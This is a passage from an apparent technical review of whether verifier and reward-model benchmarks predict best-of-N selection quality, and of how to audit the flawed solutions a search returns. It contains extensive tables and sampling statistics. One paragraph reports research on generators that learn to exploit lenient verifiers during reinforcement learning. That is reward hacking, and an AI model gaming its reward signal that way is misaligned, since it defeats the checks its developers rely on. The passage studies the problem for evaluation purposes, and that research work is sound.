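Because the reward models vary so widely in quality, the 0.87 correlation mostly shows that the benchmark separates poor ones from good ones. The correlation may be much lower among the few candidates that a user would seriously consider. Many of the 113 are also variants that the team trained with different data, starting models or settings, so they aren't fully independent. Even with a correlation of 0.87, the spread in best-of-16 results among reward models with the same benchmark score is about half the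 spread among all of them (√(1 − 0.87²) is 0.49).

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the same question in an artificial setting where they could define the truth. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each model. They then treated each model in turn as the true judge and the other nine as imperfect substitutes. For all 90 combinations, they measured how often the substitute agreed with the judge on pairs of responses, and how much of the possible improvement best-of-N lost by relying on the substitute.

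More accurate substitutes usually lost less, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.66, but substitutes with similar accuracy could have quite different losses. The correlation was only 0.47 when the team used the reward models to train a generator instead of to select responses. Malik and colleagues also found their benchmark much less informative about training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a reason for the weaker correlation in training: accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some do no damage.

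Accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted losses in mathematics much better than accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts did. The Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, was 0.61 for mathematics prompts and 0.24 to 0.34 for the others. Among the eleven PRMs of Zhang and colleagues, Somers' D between F1 on ProcessBench's MATH cases and best-of-8 accuracy on MATH is 0.60, or 0.39 without the top two PRMs. For OlympiadBench, the figures are only 0.42 and 0.11. Matching the problems evidently helps in some cases, but it doesn't guarantee a useful prediction.

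*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's accuracy on other models' responses can mislead about its accuracy on the responses it will actually score. But when Wen and colleagues rebuilt their test with responses only from the generator used in best-of-N, the correlation didn't improve (0.64, against 0.75 with the original mixture). This may be because their reward models differed only in the amount of random label noise, which should hurt them equally on every generator. The ranking of Jia and colleagues' PRMs, which learned by different methods, did change with the generator.

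There is also some evidence from outside mathematics. Scores on *PRMB* (2026), a counselling dialogue benchmark unrelated to PRMBench, had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N performance. The correlation for RewardBench 2 on the same task was 0.63. The reported significance levels imply that only nine reward models were tested. Best-of-N performance was measured by similarity to a human counsellor's wording, which is a very different standard from the correctness of a proof.

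### Telling problems apart is not enough

A verifier can look accurate on solutions pooled from different problems without being able to choose between two solutions to the same problem. Suppose a generator writes ten solutions to an easy problem, nine of them correct, and ten to a hard problem, only one of them correct. A verifier gives every solution to the easy problem 0.9 and every solution to the hard one 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.5, it accepts nine of the ten correct solutions and only one of the ten flawed ones. But within each problem all the candidates have the same score, so best-of-N picks at random.

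Landesberg (2026) measured this effect in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring response achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random pick.

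Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two responses to the same prompt the same score in about two-thirds of comparisons. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 directly which response was better raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%. Some of those pairs were easy because they included a deliberately bad response. Landesberg notes that the gains were less consistent in stricter tests with four candidates.

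These were chat prompts without objectively correct answers, so the percentages may not carry over to mathematics, but direct comparison seems to matter there too. Zhang and colleagues used QwQ-32B-Preview (F1 of 71.5) and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (F1 of 61.2) as critics for best-of-8 selection. When each critic judged the steps of every solution separately and the team kept the solution with the highest share of correct steps, the two did about equally well, with QwQ at 65.3% and Qwen at 65.5%. When the critics compared solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament, QwQ reached 67.6% and Qwen 66.6%. With a 72-billion-parameter generator, QwQ's lead grew to 2.6 points.

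A plausible explanation is that all solutions in which a critic finds no error tie for first place under the share-of-steps rule, so QwQ's better judgment can't affect the choice among them. F1 may therefore measure a real ability that a poor selection method doesn't use.

ProcessBench partly guards against verifiers that only recognise how hard a problem is, because such verifiers can't identify the wrong step. But its F1 score doesn't compare solutions to the same problem, so it can't show how often a verifier would rank a correct solution above a flawed one.

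### Does best-of-N punish strict verifiers?

So far, best-of-N accuracy has been the measure of good selection, but it counts a flawed solution as a success if the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues had people read randomly chosen solutions with right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the generator in their main tests. A substantial share contained errors, and the share was larger on harder problems, as in ProcessBench.

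When a strict verifier picks a sound solution over a flawed one with the right answer, its final-answer accuracy doesn't change, because both answers are right. Its accuracy falls when it picks a wrong answer over the flawed solution, which is most likely if none of the candidates is sound. For example, a generator might attempt 100 problems and write at least one sound solution for 60 of them. For another 20, some of its solutions have the right answer, but none has sound reasoning. For the last 20, every answer is wrong.

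Suppose a strict verifier finds a sound solution to 54 of the first 60 problems and picks a wrong answer on the other 6. On the next 20 problems it gives every candidate a low score, and its choice has the right answer half the time. A lenient verifier mostly judges the answer. It picks the right one on 57 of the first 60 problems, though only 45 of those solutions are sound, and on 18 of the next 20:

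| Selected solutions, out of 100 | Strict verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 54 | 45 |
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong answer | 36 | 25 |
| Best-of-N accuracy | 64% | 75% |
| Flawed share of all selections | 46% | 55% |

The lenient verifier scores 11 points higher on best-of-N, although it selects more flawed solutions. A benchmark that scored the strict verifier higher would therefore correlate negatively with best-of-N scores, but it would better indicate which verifier selects sound reasoning.

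The example shows that the objection is possible, but the published results give it only limited support. If strictness hurt selection in practice, the PRMs that best detect errors behind right answers should do badly in best-of-N. Yet the two PRMs that located the most errors in ProcessBench's 521 flawed solutions with right answers were also the two best selectors among the PRMs. Their other strengths outweighed any harm from strictness.

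Among the other nine PRMs, Somers' D between detecting these errors and best-of-8 accuracy is −0.17, and its sign is consistent with the objection. But D rises to 0.14 when two PRMs, EurusPRM-Stage1 and EurusPRM-Stage2, are excluded. Both reject more than half of the correct solutions in every part of ProcessBench, which is a simpler explanation for their poor selection.

The comparison of label sources also tests this objection. If flawed solutions with right answers explained why Monte Carlo labels beat human labels in best-of-8, the advantage should grow from GSM8K to MATH to OlympiadBench, as the share of such solutions does. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels was ahead by 0.1 points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH, but the one trained on human labels was ahead by 0.4 on OlympiadBench. These differences are too small to refute the objection, but they don't support it.

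More recently, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that training a reward model called CRM on final answers as well as steps raised its average best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 from 72.1% to 73.4%. This is consistent with the objection, because learning to recognise right answers would improve best-of-N accuracy even if the selected reasoning were no sounder. But it would also help the reward model avoid solutions that really are wrong, so the gain alone doesn't confirm the objection.

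A small difference in the quality of reasoning would still be enough to change the rankings. The share of selected solutions that are sound is

sound share = best-of-N accuracy × (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the flawed share among selected solutions with right answers. The PRM with human labels had an accuracy of 64.9%. If 20% of its right answers rested on flawed reasoning, its sound share would be 51.9%. The Monte Carlo PRM, at 65.9%, would fall below that as soon as its own *r* passed 21.2%. Nobody could rule out a difference of little more than one percentage point in *r* without reading a very large number of selected solutions.

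None of the studies discussed here has measured the correlation that would settle the question, between many verifiers' benchmark scores and the false discovery rates that careful readers find among the solutions each one selects. Wang and colleagues had people read selected solutions, but they used only one ORM and one PRM, and Moshkov and colleagues audited acceptance rules built from the same three models. The correlations from −0.05 to 0.87 all use other measures of success, which in mathematics means whether the final answer is correct.

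## How do benchmark errors differ from the errors a search selects?

A benchmark tests every verifier on the same errors, while the errors a search returns are only those its own verifier ranked first. The two sets can also differ in which models made the mistakes, whether someone inserted them deliberately, how reliable the labels are, and how often a wrong final answer reveals the mistake.

### Verifiers on frontier-model proofs

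Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers on Hard2Verify, their collection of frontier-model solutions to olympiad-level problems, in October 2025. One of their tasks copies ProcessBench and uses the same F1 score. Six of the verifiers also appear in the ProcessBench comparison by Zhang and colleagues:

| Verifier | ProcessBench, average F1 | Omni-MATH part only | Hard2Verify F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
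| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 71.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 66.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 52.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 43.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 21.0 | 8.4 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 36.4 | 19.2 | 7.5 |

Every score fell by more than half, but 13 of the 15 pairs of verifiers kept their order. Both exceptions involve Llama-3.3-70B, which fell below the Skywork PRMs. ProcessBench results predicted the ranking of these six verifiers fairly well but predicted their scores poorly.

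Another task shows the false-positive rate directly, which F1 does not. The verifier judges every step, and it accepts a solution only if every step passes. The counts and percentages below are calculations from the published rates:

| Critic model | Correct solutions accepted (of 42) | Flawed solutions accepted (of 158) | First error located | Flawed among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36 | 10 | 68% | 22% |
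| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 15 | 51% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 37 | 32 | 51% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 41 | 47 | 37% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 65 | 24% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 41 | 126 | 6% | 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 41 | 132 | 4% | 76% |

Since 79% of the solutions are flawed, Llama-3.3-70B was barely more useful than accepting everything. GPT-5 accepted only 6% of the flawed solutions. It located the first error in 68% of them and rejected the other 26% but blamed a different step. Blaming a different step would do no harm in best-of-N.

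Similarly, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B located the first error in only 28% of flawed solutions but rejected 78% of them, so its fall to 37.3 doesn't mean that it let most of them through. It also rejected almost half of the correct solutions. The PRM figures are less certain, because the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 100 solutions, 18 of them correct. The team probably used the solutions outside this sample to tune the cut-offs.

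Weak critics fail mainly by accepting gaps. Seed-OSS-36B, a mid-sized open model, approved Gemini 2.5 Pro's faulty step about the two polynomials, described earlier. It also approved a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that split a problem into cases and handled only the odd case.

Longer reasoning raised gpt-oss-120B's F1 on individual steps from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. A majority vote over up to 16 quick judgments by the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought no real gain, as one would expect if the judgments share the same mistakes. Asking for a verdict on every step, rather than only for the first error, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 for locating errors from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6.

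Pandit and colleagues also found that models verified their own steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps, which they consider encouraging. But a verifier that approved every step would be right exactly as often as the steps are correct, so this comparison sets a low standard for verifiers.

### Same problems, different generators

Hard2Verify's problems are harder than ProcessBench's, and most ask for proofs. Its markers were also stricter about gaps, and the models that wrote its solutions are stronger. Any of these differences could lower a verifier's score.

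Comparisons within Hard2Verify suggest that how easily an error is caught depends on which model made it. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 worked on the same problems and then served as verifiers. All three caught Claude's errors most easily, and Gemini's were the hardest to catch, even for Gemini itself. But the measure may exaggerate the difference. Hard2Verify marks every step that depends on an error as wrong, so a verifier that detects one early error can get credit for many steps.

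*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) isolated the generator's effect more carefully. Fifteen models wrote solutions and judged one another's, and a solution counted as correct if its final answer was correct. To compare errors fairly, the paper used only problems on which every generator had produced at least one wrong answer. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. Verifiers rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong ones they accepted.

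Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of errors generators make. Weak generators contradict themselves, which a verifier can detect from the written solution. A strong generator may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there. Judgments by a separate model confirmed that such surface errors become rarer as generators improve.

Some of the effect could also come from wrong reference answers. If the reference is wrong, a correct solution counts as an error, and a verifier that accepts it counts as mistaken. A strong generator makes fewer real errors, so these mislabeled solutions would make up a larger share of its recorded errors.

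The precision ceiling discussed earlier favours strong generators only if the verifier's error rates are the same for weak and strong generators. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution, its *t*/*f* would be 3.1 on solutions from Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 on those from Qwen3-32B, so it could barely improve the stronger model's output. In one test on fairly easy problems, filtering with GPT-4o narrowed the gap between a 9-billion- and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 10.3 points to 2.5.

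### When a higher cut-off solves the problem

Iyengar found the same pattern in code in 2026, replicating a result by Stroebl and colleagues. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests rose with the model's accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The share was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B and 31% for GPT-4o. The correlation was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, and the share also rose with accuracy across three generators on a set of programming-contest problems.

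Results differed for verifiers that give scores. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored wrong MATH-500 answers from the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. At a fixed cut-off, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. He then set a separate cut-off for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these cut-offs, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under only 9 of the 19, about as many as expected by chance.

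The reward models had apparently given higher scores to all of the larger model's solutions. If every solution by a generator gains 0.1, more wrong ones pass a cut-off of 0.5, but raising the cut-off to 0.6 undoes the change. Best-of-N with a single generator isn't affected, because the order of the solutions stays the same. A search that mixes two generators would favour the one with the inflated scores.

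This evidence covers only two generators from one family, on problems with short answers. It may still apply to some of Zhou and colleagues' results. Their verifiers already accepted most correct solutions from weak generators and nearly all from strong ones, so a general increase in leniency would mainly have added false positives. But unit tests and yes-or-no judges have no cut-off to adjust, so they accept the extra errors whatever the cause.

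### Do rankings carry over from planted to natural errors?

Two published lists allow a rough check. Six PRMs appear both in the PRMBench results of Song and colleagues, where nearly all the errors are planted, and in the ProcessBench results of Zhang and colleagues, where all are natural:

| PRM | PRMScore (planted) | ProcessBench F1 (natural) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 78.3 |
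| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 65.5 | 73.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 42.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 61.1 | 36.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 54.2 | 26.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.0 | 31.5 |

Only the last two change places, which gives a Somers' D of 0.87. Unrelated rankings would agree or disagree this strongly less than 2% of the time. The score gaps are less consistent. Skywork-PRM-7B is half a point behind Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on planted errors but 31 points behind on natural ones. Skywork-PRM-7B also has two published PRMScores, and using the lower one (36.2) reduces D to 0.47.

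Improvements from training carried over from planted errors to natural ones less well than the ranking did. PRISM and the training on planning puzzles each raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's PRMScore by at least two points but barely changed its ProcessBench average. A developer who tunes a PRM on planted errors may therefore gain little on natural ones.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT and tested it on code with bugs that contractors had inserted and on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. Human raters found its critiques more comprehensive than ChatGPT's on both sets, but with only two critics, this is weak evidence that rankings on inserted bugs carry over to natural ones.

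The natural bugs were easier for people to find than the inserted ones. Contractors had tried to make the inserted bugs subtle, and were asked to check that a critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. Inserted errors can therefore be harder to find than natural ones if someone works to make them so.

A more worrying result comes from Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They trained three small models to notice planted errors in four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. To test a model, they cut a solution off just after its first error and checked whether the model announced a mistake in the next step. The natural errors came from a sister model that had trained only on correct solutions:

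| Model and task | Planted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Random planting can produce the same errors a model makes naturally. In multiplication, 10,000 random planted errors included an exact copy of the natural one in at least 95% of the cases examined. Gemma 3 still missed most natural errors. A likely reason is that a model tends to make mistakes to which it assigns a high probability, and misses them afterwards for the same reason. A random planted error is more likely to look out of place.

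These were toy tasks, and the models were checking errors made by a closely related model, so a separate verifier might do better. But many verifiers are closely related to their generators. For example, Zhang and colleagues built Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model that generated the solutions in their main best-of-8 test.

The choice of planted errors also affects how hard a benchmark looks. In *MAMath-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-agent systems on math problems with images, several systems caught nearly all repeated or plainly wrong steps, but none caught more than about a third of the redundant steps, and most caught almost no swapped steps.

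### What happened to the disputed solutions?

Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions they collected for ProcessBench because no three of five experts gave the same verdict. The voting rule suggests that this removed some of the subtlest errors but not all of them, though nobody has published an analysis of the discarded solutions.

If five experts give only two different verdicts, at least three of them must agree. Every discarded solution therefore received at least three different verdicts, and at least two experts blamed different steps, so the discarded solutions are ones whose errors are hard to locate. If at least three experts overlook an error and report that nothing is wrong, the solution enters the benchmark as correct. Zheng and colleagues removed such solutions when the final answer was wrong, but they had no similar check for solutions with right answers.

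If each expert has a 40% chance of spotting an error, and those who spot it name the same step, the solution has a 68% chance of being labelled correct. A verifier that finds the error is then marked wrong for rejecting the solution. This could matter for the best verifiers. If 3% of the 1,179 solutions labelled correct contained an overlooked error, that would be about 35 solutions, more than half as many as the roughly 60 that o1-mini seemed to reject wrongly.

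The true share of wrong labels in ProcessBench is unknown, and there seems to be no published re-annotation that measured it. Huang and colleagues found errors that human graders had missed, but they looked only at proofs where the model and the graders disagreed, so their figures don't give a general rate of label errors.

McAleese and colleagues describe a similar filter in their code data. Their natural bugs were easy for people to find partly because a person had already caught each one. An error is included in ProcessBench only if three people caught it, whereas a search can return errors that no person would notice.

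### Verifiers that look at the answer

In best-of-N, a response's lowest step score strongly influences its overall score if the step scores are multiplied, and determines it if the minimum is used. Four PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of Zhang and colleagues' responses, so these PRMs act partly as outcome reward models.

A PRM that gives the last step a low score when the answer looks wrong helps reject wrong answers. In the 4-by-6 garden problem, such a PRM might score the three steps 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, because 120 dollars looks wrong. The product is 0.17, so the solution ranks below any reasonable alternative even though the PRM gave the mistaken step 2 a high score. In the 3-by-6 garden, the same mistake leads to the correct answer of 90 dollars, so the last step might score 0.95, which raises the product to 0.81.

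Suppose 30% of a generator's solutions to a problem are sound, 20% are flawed but reach the right answer, and 50% reach a wrong answer. A verifier that only recognises right answers removes the wrong solutions and chooses at random among the rest. This lowers the chance that the selected solution is unsound from 70% to 40%. Drawing more solutions brings final-answer accuracy closer to 100%, but it doesn't bring the chance of an unsound solution below 40%.

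A low last score doesn't prove that a PRM is grading the answer. A PRM that judges whether everything *so far* is correct should also give low scores to all the steps after an error, including the last. The detection rates on ProcessBench's MATH problems are better evidence (the last column is a calculation from the published rates):

| PRM | Lowest score on last step | Errors located, right answer (%) | Errors located, wrong answer (%) |
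|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | over 40% of responses | 26.6 | 47 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | over 40% | 27.7 | 38 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | over 40% | 25.5 | 35 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | over 40% | 12.8 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | much less often | 68.1 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | much less often | 76.6 | 74 |

All four PRMs with this tendency located fewer errors in solutions with a correct final answer than in solutions with a wrong one, while the two PRMs without it showed no such drop. Some other PRMs show a similar gap, so the tendency may not be the only cause.

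Critic models can take the same shortcut. Zhou and colleagues noticed that their verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections. Comparing results also can't reveal flaws in a solution that reaches the same answer as the verifier.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests whether a judge checks the reasoning in a solution as well as the answer. One of its edits deletes the last quarter of a correct solution's reasoning and puts the right answer back at the end. A judge that rejects the result must have checked the reasoning, since the answer is still correct.

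### The difference that better data can't remove

Benchmark designers could fix many of these problems by using current generators and natural errors, having more experts check the labels, and reporting flawed solutions with correct final answers separately. A user could even build a benchmark with the planned search's generator and problems, and pay for perfect labels. Its flawed solutions would then be a representative sample of the generator's errors. The flawed solutions returned by the search would still not be representative, because the search selects those that the verifier rated above all the other candidates.

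Two verifiers, P and Q, could get the same benchmark score by each accepting 10 of the same 100 flawed solutions. If P's ten confuse area with perimeter and Q's ten leave out a necessary condition, a search with P will mostly return the first kind of error and a search with Q will mostly return the second. A new benchmark made from the errors that P's search returned would not compare the verifiers fairly, because P has already accepted those errors. P would fail nearly every case and Q would catch most of them, although neither verifier is better than the other.

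Training on selected errors, as OpenAI did with PRM800K, helps. But once the PRM has learned to reject those errors, other errors take their place at the top of its ranking. These may be far fewer, and a verifier that always ranked a correct solution first would return a flawed one only when it had no correct candidate. Still, the errors collected before retraining are ones the old verifier missed, and the retrained verifier may miss different ones.

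Reinforcement learning provides some evidence that this difference matters, because a generator trained on a verifier's scores can learn to produce whatever the verifier overrates. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that a verifier's selection error on a grid of test cases predicted this exploitation in its experiments, while the verifier's accuracy did not. Generators exploited verifiers that were biased towards acceptance, whereas verifiers biased towards rejection only weakened the training. The experiments used formal access rules, for which a program can compute the correct verdict exactly, and no generator had more than 4 billion parameters. Whether selection error would predict exploitation equally well in a search over mathematical proofs is untested.

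## How can errors among selected solutions be measured directly?

The surest way to find out how often a search returns flawed solutions is to run it and check what it returns. The auditor first holds constant everything that could change the result: the generator, the verifier, the rule for combining its scores, the selection method, the problems and N. The problems should be a random sample of those the search will face, because the share of flawed solutions depends heavily on difficulty. The verifier then picks one solution per problem. A person, a formal proof checker or another verifier with a known error rate checks each pick without access to its score.

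Where the answers are known, much of this checking needs no human reader, because a wrong answer already shows that the solution is flawed. Suppose a search over 200 problems returns 60 wrong answers, and readers find faulty reasoning in 28 of the other 140 solutions. Then 44% of all the selected solutions are flawed, as are 20% of those with right answers. Both figures are false discovery rates and are worth reporting for each N, and separately for easy and hard problems. If the system can decline to submit a solution, the auditor also needs to report how often it did, since a verifier can keep its flawed share low by accepting almost nothing.

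### How many solutions to read

In the Nemotron audit, 2 of the 25 accepted proofs earned less than full marks. That is 8%, but 25 proofs are too few to pin the rate down. The table gives exact 95% limits for audits of various sizes:

| Solutions read | Flawed | Flawed share | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2 | 8% | 1% to 26% |
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 4% to 15% |
| 300 | 24 | 8% | 5% to 12% |
| 25 | 0 | 0% | at most 11% |
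| 60 | 0 | 0% | at most 5% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | at most 1% |

A short calculation gives the last three rows. If the true flawed share is *r*, the chance that 60 solutions are all sound is (1 − *r*)^60. This falls to 5% when *r* is 4.9%, so a clean audit of 60 solutions can't rule out any share below that. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of solutions read.

Comparing two verifiers takes far more reading than auditing one. If 10% of one verifier's selected solutions are flawed and 15% of the other's are, an auditor needs to read about 680 solutions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Letting both verifiers choose from the same candidates reduces the reading, because a solution they both pick only needs to be read once.

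These limits assume that every solution comes from a different problem. Solutions to the same problem tend to share mistakes, so they carry less information. Moshkov and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole problems instead of single proofs in their wider audit of 300 proofs. One of their verifiers accepted 31.6% of the 177 incorrect proofs, with an interval from 17.9% to 45.4%. If the proofs had been independent, the interval would have been half as wide, so the 177 proofs gave about as much information as 44 independent ones.

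*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight solutions to the same problem. At that correlation, eight solutions to one problem would provide only as much information as about 1.7 solutions to different problems (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)). An auditor with a fixed budget should therefore add problems before adding solutions per problem.

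### Weighting a stratified sample

Auditors often read extra solutions from the groups where they expect errors. They then have to weight the results. Suppose a search has selected 1,000 solutions, 700 to easy problems and 300 to hard ones, and readers check 50 from each group. They find 2 flawed solutions to easy problems (4%) and 15 to hard problems (30%). Simply pooling the 100 readings gives 17%, which is too high because hard problems make up half of the sample but only 30% of the search. The weighted estimate is

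0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 30% = 11.8%

The estimate's standard error is the square root of the sum, over the groups, of *W*² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*, where *W* is the group's share of the search, *r* is the share of its solutions that are flawed, and *n* is the number read. Here it is 2.7 points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 17%. For a fixed total number of solutions read, the interval is narrowest when *n* is proportional to *W* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)). That product is almost the same for the two groups, so reading 50 from each was close to ideal.

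Weighting could also change the Nemotron results for acceptance rules that the team didn't use. The looser rule of 14 favourable judgments out of 16 would have accepted another 27 correct and 28 incorrect proofs, all from the part of the audit that covered only a sample of the proofs. If each of those represented five proofs in the pool, the rule would accept 158 correct and 142 incorrect proofs. Flawed proofs would then make up 47% of those accepted, compared with 38% without weights.

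### One pool, many values of N

An auditor can get results for several values of N from a single pool of solutions to each problem. *AgentV-RL* (2026) describes a suitable set-up, in which the generator wrote 128 solutions to each problem and every verifier chose from the same 128. To simulate a search with N = 8, the auditor draws eight solutions at random from that pool.

For best-of-N, the draws don't even need simulating. Rank the M solutions in the pool by score. The solution at rank *i* wins if the draw includes it and the other N − 1 solutions all rank below it, which happens with probability

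C(M − *i*, N − 1) / C(M, N)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Adding up these probabilities for all the flawed solutions gives the expected flawed share for that problem. The formula also shows how many solutions someone has to read. With a pool of 128:

| N | Chance that the draw includes the top-ranked solution | Top-ranked solutions that cover 95% of choices |
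|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6% | 39 |
| 32 | 25% | 10 |
| 64 | 50% | 5 |
| 128 | 100% | 1 |

Large searches therefore take few readings to audit, but small ones would need 39 per problem. Shuffling the pool and reading only the highest-scoring solution among the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 covers all eight values of N with less work. Each doubling changes the highest-scoring solution half of the time, so this takes only 4.5 readings per problem on average. The estimate for each N is noisier than one from a fully labelled pool, but it is unbiased, and the time saved can be used to check more problems.

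Some selection methods have to be evaluated on random draws of candidates. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) run programs on new inputs and favour those whose outputs agree with the largest group. A program's score then depends on which other programs are in the draw, so ranking the whole pool once isn't enough. For N = 8, they averaged the results over 100 random draws of eight candidates.

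However, a hundred draws from one pool reuse the same solutions, so more draws add no information about what another 128 solutions would contain. As N approaches M, nearly every draw contains the same few top solutions. Resampling also can't reproduce guided search, where the verifier influences which solutions the generator finishes, so the auditor has to run that search again for every verifier and every N.

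### Forecasting from a small pilot

Iyengar's SPLIT method is designed to predict the results of a large search from a small labelled trial. The trial typically has 8 to 64 solutions per problem, each with a correctness label and the verifier's verdict or score. From these, SPLIT estimates how solve rates vary between problems and how often the verifier accepts correct and incorrect solutions. It also estimates how often different generators fail on the same problems and how often repeated judge calls make the same mistake. It then uses the success formula discussed earlier to predict the result of every combination of generators, samples and checks within the budget, and chooses the best.

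Small pilots produce extreme counts, so SPLIT adjusts each problem's solve rate using the results from the other problems. A problem with no correct solutions in eight attempts probably has a solve rate above zero. If solve rates across the pilot followed a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 1.5 (an average of 25%), that problem's estimated solve rate would be (0 + 0.5) / (8 + 2), or 5%.

Iyengar calibrated SPLIT on half of the problems in each dataset and tested its choices on the other half. In every setting, a version of SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while each fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, rejecting every fix that scored below 0.5 reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent made only one attempt, because there was no other fix to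 use. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient cut-off for two and a stricter one for four or more.

SPLIT can pick the right option even when its estimates are inaccurate, for example if it overestimates every option by ten points. On MATH with a simulated verifier, its largest error across the options averaged 11.1 points, yet its choices lost only 0.54 points. This small loss doesn't show that SPLIT's estimates are accurate enough to determine whether 5% or 15% of selected solutions are flawed.

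As a forecaster, SPLIT has a mixed record against a power law, a simple curve fitted to the pilot results:

| Forecast | Largest N | Average error of SPLIT (points) | Average error of power law (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted solutions, simulated verifier | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Accepted programs, public tests of CodeContests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Software fixes above a score cut-off | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
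| Software fix with the highest score | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Coverage on MATH and CodeContests | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

SPLIT does well where imperfect verification makes success level off, which a power law doesn't predict. Its loss on highest-score selection matters more for best-of-N. Best-of-N forecasts depend on the few solutions with the highest scores, and a pilot contains hardly any of them. When Iyengar replaced the observed extremes of the score distribution with those of a normal curve, the forecast for N = 16 went from 2.4 points too high to 7.4 points too low.

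The pilot must also come from the generator that will run the search. When Iyengar used the oldest of 175 software agents as a pilot for the rest, every forecasting method badly underestimated coverage if the pilot was small. SPLIT predicts whatever the labels measure, so to forecast the share of flawed reasoning, someone has to read the pilot solutions instead of checking only their answers.

Averaging a verifier's error rates over all problems can also distort a forecast of how many accepted solutions are flawed. Suppose half of the solutions to each of two problems are correct. On one problem, the verifier accepts 90% of correct and 90% of flawed solutions, so half of what it accepts is flawed. On the other, it accepts 50% of correct and 10% of flawed solutions, so one accepted solution in six is flawed. The flawed share averages 33% across the two problems. Averaging the acceptance rates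 first gives 70% for correct solutions and 50% for flawed ones, which wrongly implies a flawed share of 42%.

Iyengar found a large error of this kind on GPQA, where nine judge calls gained 4.8 points over one at N = 64. SPLIT predicted a gain of 10.0 points from pooled rates, but 4.6 points when it kept each question's rates together. On the software issues, pooling also led to worse choices of cut-off, which fell 2.36 points short of the best one, compared with 0.33 points without pooling.

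### When the reference check is wrong

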